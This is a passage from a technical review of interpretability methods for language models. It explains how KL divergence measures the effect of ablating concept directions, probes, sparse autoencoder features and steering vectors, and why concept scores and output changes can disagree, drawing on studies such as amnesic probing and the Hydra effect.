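The mean KL divergence depends on which prompts it is averaged over. Suppose an ablation produces a divergence of 0.5 nats wherever the concept matters and zero elsewhere. The mean is then 0.5 nats on target prompts, if the concept matters at every position measured, but only 0.005 nats on ordinary text where it matters at 1 per cent of positions. A single average over target and unrelated prompts mixes evidence that the model uses the direction, which comes from the target prompts, with the ablation's side effects on the unrelated ones.

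Some experiments compare only the prediction after the last token of the prompt, which makes sense when the next token is the answer, as with a question about China's capital. Others average over every position in a text. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies models with several parallel residual streams instead of one, averages over all tokens. If only the last token of a 50-token prompt depends on the concept, averaging over all positions can shrink the measured effect fiftyfold.

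**Mean or percentiles.** A mean of 0.01 nats can come from a change of 0.01 at every position or from a change of 1 nat at one position in a hundred, which the median would not show. McDougall and colleagues sorted their examples into 100 groups by the size of the divergence and found that their account of the attention head worked better in the most affected group than overall. Reporting an upper percentile alongside the mean is an easy way to distinguish rare, large effects from common, small ones.

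The full sum may run over a hundred thousand tokens or more. A researcher can shorten it by keeping only the most likely tokens and pooling the rest into one entry, but pooling can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, a change in the total probability of the concept's words sets a minimum for the KL divergence. Picozzi saw the effect of pooling when comparing different models. He converted each next-token distribution into a distribution over the first byte of the text that follows, which pools tokens that start with the same byte, and the divergence fell for every pair of models.

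Dropping the other tokens and rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 has a less predictable effect, because it can lower or raise the KL divergence. In the three-token example, dropping the third token lowers it from 0.120 to 0.111. But if an ablation only moves probability among the kept tokens, and they hold 80 per cent of the total, rescaling raises it by a quarter.

Many systems divide the logits by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 halves every logit shift. This alone would cut a small KL divergence to a quarter, but the higher temperature also flattens the original distribution, which changes how much each token's shift counts. *Ablate and Rescue* uses a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

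Researchers usually give the intact and ablated models the same text at every step. If each model wrote its own continuation, the two texts would soon differ, and later comparisons would measure the effect of different preceding words as well as the effect of the ablation. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core*, the intact model writes a response, and the ablated model predicts each token of that response from the same preceding tokens.

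### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts, $P$ and $Q$, is also a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

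This is the chain rule for the KL divergence, where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token response. A typical response from the intact model is then about $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely under the intact model as under the ablated one.

KL divergence averages over texts drawn from its first distribution, $P$. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and the intact model generates the texts by sampling from its full distribution, measuring on those fixed texts gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence over whole responses. The ablated model doesn't need to generate any text.

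If the altered model comes first in the KL divergence, the texts have to come from the altered model. Entesari and colleagues put the altered model first but measure on texts from the original model, so, as they point out, their figure isn't the divergence over whole responses. It doesn't fully account for texts that the altered model produces but the original would rarely write, where the two models' predictions might differ much more.

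### Judging dimensions, heads and features

Timkey and van Schijndel used the KL divergence to check whether the geometry of a model's activations reflects what the model uses. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 entries per activation. They set one entry at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions on English Wikipedia. They compared each entry's share of the total divergence with its share of the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens.

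The two rankings disagreed badly. In two of XLNet's later layers, a single entry accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity. Yet in XLNet and GPT-2, removing the entries that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and the dominant entries often mattered more than an ordinary one, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. The models are old and the experiment removes single entries rather than concept directions, but the result is an early, clear example of a strong geometric signal with little effect on the output.

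McDougall and colleagues used the divergence differently, to measure how complete an explanation is. They first replaced the attention head's direct contribution to the output with its average, which gave a mean divergence $\overline{D}_{\text{all}}$. They then deleted everything the head does except the behaviour they had proposed, namely lowering the logits of earlier words that the model is about to repeat. This gave a smaller divergence, $\overline{D}_{\text{rest}}$. The share of the head's effect that the proposed behaviour explains is

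$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rest}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{all}}}$$

It was 76.9 per cent on a large sample of web text, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head changed the output most.

The same calculation with the loss gave 82 per cent when rises and falls could cancel, and 45 per cent when the researchers used the absolute size of each change. The claim about "most of the head's behaviour" therefore depends partly on the metric. The percentage also needs to be compared with those for other heads. One part of the deletion restricts which earlier words the head responds to, and the other restricts what it does in response. Applied alone, these parts also gave more than 50 per cent for many other heads, although the full deletion gave a higher figure for this head than for any other.

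*Ablate and Rescue* uses a ratio of the same form. The paper removes two of a model's parallel streams, restores one of them, and reports the share of the divergence that the restoration undoes.

Most recent work with this measure ablates the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Setting one feature to zero is similar to directional ablation, except that the autoencoder determines how much of the direction is present.

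The autoencoder rewrites activations imperfectly, so using it changes the model's output even without ablation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the divergence that rewriting alone causes. If rewriting alone causes a divergence of 0.10 nats and rewriting without a feature causes 0.13 nats, that feature's importance is 0.03 nats.

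The subtraction doesn't isolate the feature perfectly. If the rewriting shifts the logits by $r$ and the ablation shifts them by a further $\delta$, then by the variance approximation the difference is

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(r+\delta)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(r)=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta)+\operatorname{Cov}_p(r,\delta)$$

The covariance makes a feature look more important if removing it pushes the output in the same direction as the rewriting error, and less important if it pushes the other way. A feature could get a negative score.

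*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares features whose weights suggest a clear meaning with features that lack one. In each sampled layer, it pairs each of 100 meaningful features with one from the other group that has nearly the same vector length and is active on the same prompt. It cuts each prompt off where the meaningful feature is most active, then measures the KL divergence over the full vocabulary at that point. The medians ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 nats when the meaningful features were removed and from 0.0001 to 0.005 nats when the matched ones were. Vector length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the pairs were matched on it. The prompts were chosen because they activate each meaningful feature most strongly, so these medians are closer to the upper end of the effect than to its typical size.

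*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports mean divergences for single features in three models before and after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. The mean fell from 0.695 to 0.268 nats in a Gemma 3 model and from 0.907 to 0.684 in a Gemma 2 model, but rose from 0.497 to 0.565 in a Llama model. Features whose directions barely changed during pruning had the same effect on the output, to within 1.2 per cent, as the other features. The previous study reports medians over different features and prompts, so comparing its figures with these does not show that features matter more in these models.

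A feature with a high divergence may also contain only part of the concept. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups features that are active on the same tokens and ranks the groups by the divergence that removing them causes in Gemma 2 2B. Typically, two or three groups had a much larger effect than the rest. The researchers also tried to redirect the model's answers, for example from China's capital to Nigeria's. Intervening on whole groups changed the country in 96 per cent of cases and the type of fact in 93 per cent. Using only the feature with the highest divergence in place of each group lowered both figures to 83 per cent.

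### Limiting the strength of steering

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but a vector that is too large produces incoherent text. Several methods therefore limit the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without steering.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steer models towards shorter written reasoning. Their vector is the difference between average activations on 50 concise and 50 verbose solutions to the same problems. To choose its strength, they prove that

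$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\tfrac14\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

which holds because the variance of the logit shift under any distribution is at most half its squared length. With their budget of 0.001 nats per token, the logit shift may have a length of at most about 0.063. They estimate how strongly the vector affects the logits, solve for the largest strength that stays within the budget, and reduce it somewhat to allow for curvature in the later layers.

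On grade-school maths problems, this cut the average reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2,610 tokens to 850, with accuracy going from 89.1 to 89.3 per cent. The chain rule largely explains how such a small budget permits such a large change. Divergence adds up across tokens, so 0.001 nats a token over 2,610 tokens comes to 2.6 nats, which is enough for very different texts. The budget is also not a strict guarantee, because the researchers use the median sensitivity over their calibration examples, and about half are more sensitive than that.

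*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps. It adds up the divergences of the steps by the chain rule and approximates each as a coefficient for that step times the squared steering strength. The method can then steer harder at steps where the coefficient is small.

Entesari and colleagues add a separate vector at every position, just before the unembedding, and adjust the vectors to raise the score that a reward model gives to the response. Their penalty is the variance approximation itself, averaged over texts from the original model. They compared it with other methods on 100 prompts, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model and responses of at most 512 tokens:

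| Method | Length of the added vectors | Divergence per response (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on approximate KL | 340 | 47.5 | 9.60 |
| No penalty | 475 | 162.2 | 9.31 |
| Penalty on vector length | 48 | 0.92 | 8.39 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 2,632 | 303.9 | 9.28 |

Even 47.5 nats is a large divergence, at least 0.09 per token. The vectors from the unpenalized method were 1.4 times as long as those from the KL penalty but caused 3.4 times the divergence. If divergence grew with the square of length, the longer vectors would cause only about twice as much, so the rest must come from the vectors' directions or from shifts too large for the quadratic approximation. Penalizing length kept the divergence below 1 nat, but the reward was below the 8.89 that the researchers got by sampling 256 unsteered responses and keeping the best.

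## Why can the concept score collapse while the output hardly changes?

Score reduction measures a change relative to the concept's starting value, while KL divergence weights each token's change by its original probability. Suppose the words that express a concept hold 2 per cent of the next-token probability, and an ablation lowers each of their logits by ln 10, or about 2.3. Their total probability falls to about 0.2 per cent. The score reduction is 90 per cent, but the KL divergence is only 0.028 nats. If the words had started with 50 per cent of the probability, the same drop in logits would have left them with 9 per cent. The score reduction would be 82 per cent and the KL divergence 0.55 nats, about 20 times as large as in the first case.

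Averaging over positions can shrink the divergence further, to 0.011 nats if the 0.55 nats occur at only one position in 50.

The concept score can fall sharply while the KL divergence stays small, even when the ablation works as intended and the model uses the concept. Processes inside the network can also cause this mismatch, but it helps to know first how large a mismatch is mathematically possible.

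### Limits on the disagreement

When the output score is a probability, a change in it sets a minimum for the divergence. The minimum comes from pooling the vocabulary into two outcomes, concept words and everything else. If the probability of the concept words goes from $P$ to $P'$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ P\ln\frac{P}{P'}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-P'}$$

The two sides are equal when the ablation shifts the logits of all the concept words by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged, as in the examples above. So 0.028 nats is the smallest divergence an ablation can cause when it cuts the concept's probability from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

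Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a simpler limit on the absolute change:

$$|P-P'|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, a probability can change by at most 7 percentage points. The score reduction can still be large if the probability was low, because the reduction is relative to the starting value. A probability of 50 per cent can fall to 43 per cent, a reduction of 14 per cent, while a probability of 5 per cent can fall to 2.5 per cent, a reduction of half. The limit also applies to averages, because the mean absolute change over a set of prompts is at most the square root of half the mean divergence.

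For long responses the limit is too loose to be useful, so the concept score can collapse while the per-token divergence looks negligible. Suppose a judge model reads whole responses, and the concept score is the share of responses that express the concept. The relevant divergence is now the sum over all the tokens, which is 2 nats for 200 tokens at 0.01 each. Pinsker's inequality then allows the score to change by up to 1, which is its full range. The two-outcome formula gives a tighter limit, but the smallest divergence that allows a fall from 90 per cent of responses to 10 per cent is still only 1.76 nats, or less than 0.009 nats per token over 200 tokens.

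Logit differences have no such limit, even for a single token. If a token has a probability of 0.1 per cent and its logit falls by 5, every logit difference involving it changes by 5, but the KL divergence is only 0.004 nats.

An internal score, such as the separation between the two classes along $u$, can also fall to zero with almost no divergence. Under the variance approximation, ablating the last activation produces a divergence proportional to the variance of $w_i\cdot u$ over the likely tokens, where $w_i$ is the unembedding row of token $i$. If all the likely tokens have the same dot product with $u$, the variance is zero and their probabilities stay the same, however far apart the two classes were along $u$.

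Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that this is common when a model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. If the only likely next words are "father" and "uncle", a small move along the direction from male to female words hardly changes the prediction, because both words are male. Even when the likely words differ in the concept, the prediction changes little if the model is confident in one of them. If two tokens' dot products with $u$ differ by 1, the variance of the dot product is 0.25 when each token has a probability of 50 per cent and 0.0099 when one has 99 per cent, so the same small ablation causes about 25 times less divergence in the confident case.

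### Directions that nothing downstream reads

A later part of the network takes in an activation by computing dot products with its own weight vectors. If $r$ is one of those vectors, and one ignores the rescaling before each layer, directional ablation changes its input by

$$r\cdot h'-r\cdot h=-(u\cdot h)(r\cdot u)$$

If $u$ is at right angles to every such $r$, removing it changes nothing downstream. Researchers choose $u$ for how well it separates two sets of sentences, without considering $r$.

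The best-known experiment on this, *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), used BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers tested six linguistic properties, including part of speech and whether a word begins or ends a phrase. To remove each property, they ran INLP (repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction) on BERT's final vectors until a new linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

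In the table, the brackets in the second column give the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and those in the last two columns give the result for random directions. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% (12.3%) | 8.53 (8.11) |
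| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% (56.5%) | 7.63 (4.61) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% (89.7%) | 3.21 (0.36) |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% (92.6%) | 1.24 (0.08) |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% (93.8%) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% (93.9%) | 0.01 (0.01) |

A linear probe could identify the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, yet removing that information changed the predictions no more than removing 36 random directions did. Removing coarse part of speech caused nine times as much divergence as its control, so the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. The comparison is not very informative for dependency labels, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions destroys nearly everything.

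Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the damage came from losing the property itself or something else the probes had picked up. They added the correct labels to the altered vectors as extra inputs and retrained the prediction step. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

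Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect on word prediction (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). Six data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of deleted directions varied from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because deleting them removed information the probe could read but hardly changed the output.

That result depends on the set-up, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy before removal was about 58 per cent. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends then caused divergences of 0.06 and 0.13, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for random directions, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. So BERT probably uses phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to work out a word from context, though not much at that layer.

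They suggest that earlier layers have already used the information. A residual stream is a running total, so information can stay readable long after the last layer that uses it. In a further experiment, they removed each property from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most at layer 6. A high probe score at the last layer may only reflect information left over from these middle layers.

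### Directions that detect and directions that change the output

Theoretical work gives another reason to expect unread directions, because detecting a concept and changing it are different tasks. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a linear representation in two ways. They prove that the definition for output words corresponds to linear probing and the definition for contexts corresponds to steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which reviews this result, explains that a "causal inner product" connects the two. Matching a direction that detects a concept to one that changes it therefore requires measuring angles with this inner product instead of the ordinary dot product.

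*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the probe vector that reads it, and the two can point in different directions. Suppose the feature "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe that responds to "cat" but not to "happy" must be at right angles to the "happy" vector, so it points along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from the "cat" vector. In a real model the probe has to avoid responding to many more features, so the angle can be much larger.

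Park, Nief and colleagues study the same problem at the softmax itself. A probe, they argue, is a rule for measuring activations, and adding it to an activation treats it as a movement, which is justified only if the ordinary notion of distance matches the way the model uses its activations. They ask which activation, among all those with a given probe reading, keeps the output distribution as close as possible to the original in KL divergence. (Directional ablation answers the same question for ordinary distance.) The derivative of the divergence with respect to the new activation $h'$ is

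$$\nabla_{h'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_q[w]-\mathbb{E}_p[w]$$

If we constrain the probe reading with a Lagrange multiplier, this difference must be a multiple of $u$. So the average unembedding row must move along the probe direction, but the activation may move in a quite different direction. For small changes, the change in the activation is proportional to $\Sigma_w^{-1}u$, where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

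For example, suppose the activations have two entries, and $\Sigma_w$ has variances of 1 and 0.01 and no covariance, so that the output depends strongly on the first entry and weakly on the second. The probe direction is $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the projection to remove is 1. Directional ablation subtracts (0.6, 0.8), which causes a divergence of 0.18 nats by the variance approximation. The change that minimizes the divergence subtracts about (0.01, 1.24) and causes 0.008 nats. Both reduce the concept score by 100 per cent, because both bring the probe's reading to zero, but directional ablation causes more than 20 times as much divergence.

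Park and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-3-4B by steering the model rather than deleting a concept. When they added the probe direction to turn verbs into their third-person forms, some of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Their method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains" and from "operate" to "operates". The theory covers only the last activation before the softmax, and they leave the geometry of intermediate layers, where most ablations are done, to later work.

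The most direct recent test in a chat model is *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026). They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often, although one might expect it to refuse more. Ablating the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best distinguished the two kinds of question did not change the model's behaviour.

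Refusal is a coarse measure, and the next-token probabilities may have moved without changing whether the model refused. The paper also compares directions by their cosine, but Galeone and colleagues conclude that a cosine cannot predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The difference in means had a cosine of −0.06 with a direction that produces refusals. However, for another behaviour, whether the model puts a code fence around its JSON output, a direction computed from activations was also nearly at right angles to a direction that gave complete control.

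They interpret one cosine, 0.12, as a small but real alignment between a detection direction and a refusal direction that they built from lists of typical opening words. But the lists overlap, with "I" and "The" on matching sides of both contrasts and "It" on opposite sides. If the unembedding rows were all equally long and orthogonal, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The 0.12 may therefore reflect the choice of words rather than the model. This doesn't weaken the main finding that the detecting directions are far from the controlling one.

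The layer also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes cases where a concept is present at a layer, but adding the direction that separates the classes does nothing because that direction is not aligned with the output projection. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a sequence concept had a measured efficiency of 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13. Steering adds a direction rather than removing one, and a direction that does nothing when added at layer 13 might still matter there in combination with others. Still, the result fits the idea that a probe can read a concept at earlier layers, before the model can turn it into words.

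### The same information in another direction

An ablation can also fail to change the output because it deletes one copy of the information while the model uses another. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape et al., 2022) illustrates this with an activation made of two identical halves. A probe may learn to use only one half, while the model's later layers may use only the other. An edit based on the probe then leaves the output unchanged, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use the concept.

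Tucker and colleagues tested whether real activations contain such copies by splitting BERT's 768 entries into two halves. They estimated the mutual information between each half and a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the original BERT, the halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats, and together they carried 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the total would have been 4.8. Most of what one half contains about syntax is therefore in the other half too. Versions of BERT trained further on question answering and on logical inference gave much the same result. A neural network estimated these figures as lower bounds, so the exact size of the overlap is uncertain.

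Tucker and colleagues then switched to a "dropout probe", which is trained with a different random selection of its input entries hidden in each batch. The probe can't rely on any one copy of the information, so it learns to use all of them. The team edited activations until the probe's output matched a different parse of an ambiguous sentence, and looked at how BERT's predictions changed.

One test sentence is "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The verb should be plural if the girl and the dog are both tall, and singular if only the dog is. Edits based on a standard probe for parse depth had little or no effect on the verb. Edits based on a dropout probe, which hid 40 per cent of its inputs, had a much larger effect, and editing towards the plural parse made plural verbs more likely. The dropout probe's edits are therefore unlikely to have been just larger and more damaging, since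 general damage would not favour the grammatically correct verb. In the question-answering version of BERT, earlier work with standard probes had found no sign that the model used syntax, but dropout probes found evidence that it did.

Multiple copies of a concept are a serious problem for directional ablation when the direction comes from a probe. The difference in means is much less affected, because the class averages differ in every linear copy and their difference includes all of them. In the example with two identical halves, deleting the difference in means removes both copies. The equal-means theorem extends this to any number of copies, as long as they are in the activations that the researcher ablates and the estimate of the direction is accurate.

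Copies of the concept can survive at other token positions, and so can nonlinear copies that don't show up in the averages. Henry's ablations suggest that the concept is also represented redundantly across layers, since no single site accounted for the whole effect.

### Later layers write the concept back

Even when an intervention completely removes a concept at one layer, later layers may recompute it from the remaining information. For example, a word's identity usually indicates its part of speech, so a layer that still has access to the word can work out its part of speech again.

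Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and training new probes at all the later ones. When BERT could see the words, removing the property at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points compared with an intact model. Removing it in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. This fits Henry's explanation that late ablations have a stronger effect because few layers remain to rebuild the concept.

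When the word was hidden, however, BERT barely rebuilt the property after its removal at layer 2. The accuracy of later probes was only 33 to 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Rebuilding therefore isn't automatic, and it seems to depend on whether the remaining information determines the concept.

If later layers write the concept back, the score recovers too. Such rewriting can therefore explain a collapsed score with an unchanged output only if the researcher measured the score at or near the ablated layer. It can't fully explain cases where the score is still low at the final layer, as in Henry's experiments.

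### Later components compensate

A model can also compensate for the removal, so that its output hardly changes even though the concept is not restored. Most evidence for this comes from experiments that remove whole layers or attention heads.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. The researchers measured each layer's importance for the most likely next token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that token's logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let the later layers run.

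In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But after McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers also made the total effect smaller. They lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

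They use a toy model to separate the two mechanisms. Let an early component produce $x$, which equals the input $u$ in the intact model, and let the output be $y=x+f$, where $f$ comes from a later component:

- **Erasure:** $f=-x$, so the output is always 0 and removing $x$ makes no difference.
- **Self-repair:** $f=0$ as long as $x$ is intact, and $f=u$ once it is gone, so the output is always $u$.

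(Here $u$ is an input, not a concept direction.) In both cases, an ablation appears to show that $x$ is unimportant. But with self-repair, $x$ is responsible for the whole output of the intact model.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The other 30 per cent of the loss still reached the output, so self-repair can substantially shrink the effect of an ablation but would not normally bring it to zero. An earlier proposal was that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the reason.

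Removing an entire layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead, across several families of models, and used ordinary text rather than prompts about facts. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

both for the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is gone, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the repair was larger than the loss, so that the prediction improved. An average over a dataset can therefore hide many different reactions to the same ablation.

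They also found that possibly 30 per cent of the repair comes from the last rescaling step before the unembedding. This step divides the activation by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the activation, the divisor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains is amplified:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

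Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor 2 per cent smaller. The logit then changes by about 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss without any compensation from later layers.

The same thing happens in directional ablation. Setting a projection to zero always shortens the activation, because

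$$\lVert h'\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-(u\cdot h)^2$$

Setting the projection to zero along a direction that holds 4 per cent of the activation's squared length reduces the divisor by about 2 per cent. Setting the projection to its average shortens the activation only if the average is closer to zero than the original projection. Rushing and Nanda saw a similar difference for a head in Pythia-160M. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, replacing its output with zero reduced the divisor every time, while replacing it with its output on another text did so 91 per cent of the time. A smaller divisor amplifies all the logits and makes the distribution more peaked, so the KL divergence may not be small even if the correct token's logit is restored.

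Something like erasure seems to happen all the time in newer models, even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in models they had not ablated. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these contributions had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly reverses the one before it. Layers further apart did not oppose each other like this, and GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. OLMo 7B learned it between 5 and 21 per cent of the way through training.

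When Patrawala and colleagues intervened on a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. If an ablation removes something the next layer would have cancelled, that layer no longer makes the correction, and later layers change little. The effect is modest for an average contribution. If the two layers' contributions have a cosine of −0.2 and equal length, the next layer cancels only a fifth of what the previous one added. But they also found a group of directions in which the next layer cancels the contribution completely. A concept direction in that group could have a high score at one layer and hardly any influence on the output.

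None of these experiments deletes a concept direction and measures the resulting KL divergence. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the Hydra effect occurs for features as well as logits. Self-repair is a plausible explanation for a small divergence after directional ablation, but the evidence is indirect.

### Finding out which explanation applies

A few more measurements on the same ablation can distinguish between these explanations. In the table, a "retrained probe" is a probe trained and tested on new ablated activations.

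| Explanation | Retrained probe at the ablated layer | Retrained probe at the final layer | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words or positions | At chance | At chance | The divergence is large where concept words are likely |
| Unread direction | At chance | At chance | Later layers add the same vectors as in the intact model, and the logits stay the same |
| Another copy | Above chance | Usually above chance | Removing the remaining copies changes the output |
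| Written back | At chance | Above chance | Removing the concept again at every later layer changes the output |
| Compensation | At chance | Either | The output changes if later layers are held to their intact contributions |

The probes should include a nonlinear one, because a linear probe can score at chance even when a nonlinear copy of the concept remains. To hold later layers to their intact contributions, we record what each one adds on the original prompt and add exactly that in the ablated run, so they can't react to the ablation. If the divergence is small when the layers can react and large when they can't, they were compensating. If it is small in both cases, the later layers probably don't read the direction, though an earlier layer may already have used it. Ablating the direction at earlier layers would show whether one did.

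Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-boundary information from BERT after the last layer, so no later layer could restore it or compensate for its loss. A new linear probe then did about as well as guessing. The remaining explanations are that the word-prediction step doesn't use the information, or that it uses a nonlinear copy that the probes could not detect.

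## When does the output change although the concept score barely falls?

An ablation can also change the next-token probabilities substantially while leaving the concept almost as readable as before. This is possible because a concept score depends on the difference between two classes of sentences, whereas the output depends on the whole activation. Ablating the exact difference in means would rule this out for linear scores at the ablated layer, but researchers work with estimates. If an estimated direction $v$ has a cosine of only 0.28 with the true difference in means, ablating it leaves 96 per cent of that difference's length. The ablation also removes everything else the activations contained along $v$, which later layers may depend on.

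### The component that all activations share

Activations share a large average component, whatever the text is about. *Centered Ablation* points out that, at the last layer, ablating a direction that overlaps with this component also changes the model's output on ordinary text.

Suppose activations have two entries and average (20, 0) without the concept and (20, 1) with it. The first entry is the shared component and the second is the concept. If the first entry varies a lot between sentences, its average will differ by chance between two small samples, so the estimated direction can tilt towards that entry. Let the estimate be $v$ = (0.96, 0.28). The projections of the two class averages onto $v$ are 19.2 and 19.48.

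| | Without the concept | With the concept | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (20, 0) | (20, 1) | 1 |
| Projection set to zero | (1.57, −5.38) | (1.30, −4.45) | 0.96 |
| Projection set to its average, 19.34 | (20.13, 0.04) | (19.87, 0.96) | 0.96 |

Zeroing and substituting the average both reduce the distance between the classes by 4 per cent. But zeroing moves both class averages by more than 19 and removes nearly all of the shared component, while substituting the average moves them by 0.14 and keeps the shared component. Since every prompt has this component, zeroing can do as much damage on unrelated prompts as on target prompts.

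However, replacing the projection with its average preserves only the constant part of the shared component. A sentence at (25, 0) has a projection of 24, so setting it to the average of 19.34 still moves the activation by 4.7.

Replacing a direction's value with its average sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. In the image classifiers tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did significantly less damage. One possible reason is that zero is a common value in such networks. According to the paper, fixing a direction at a value it rarely takes would probably harm a network badly.

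A large shared component may also have little effect on the output. For example, when Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant entries in GPT-2, its predictions hardly changed.

### Directions that carry other concepts

The arithmetic in the table also applies if the first entry encodes another concept, such as formality, and the sentences with the target concept happen to be more formal than the others. Substituting the average then helps less, because formality varies from text to text and the ablation removes part of that variation. The output can change wherever the model uses formality.

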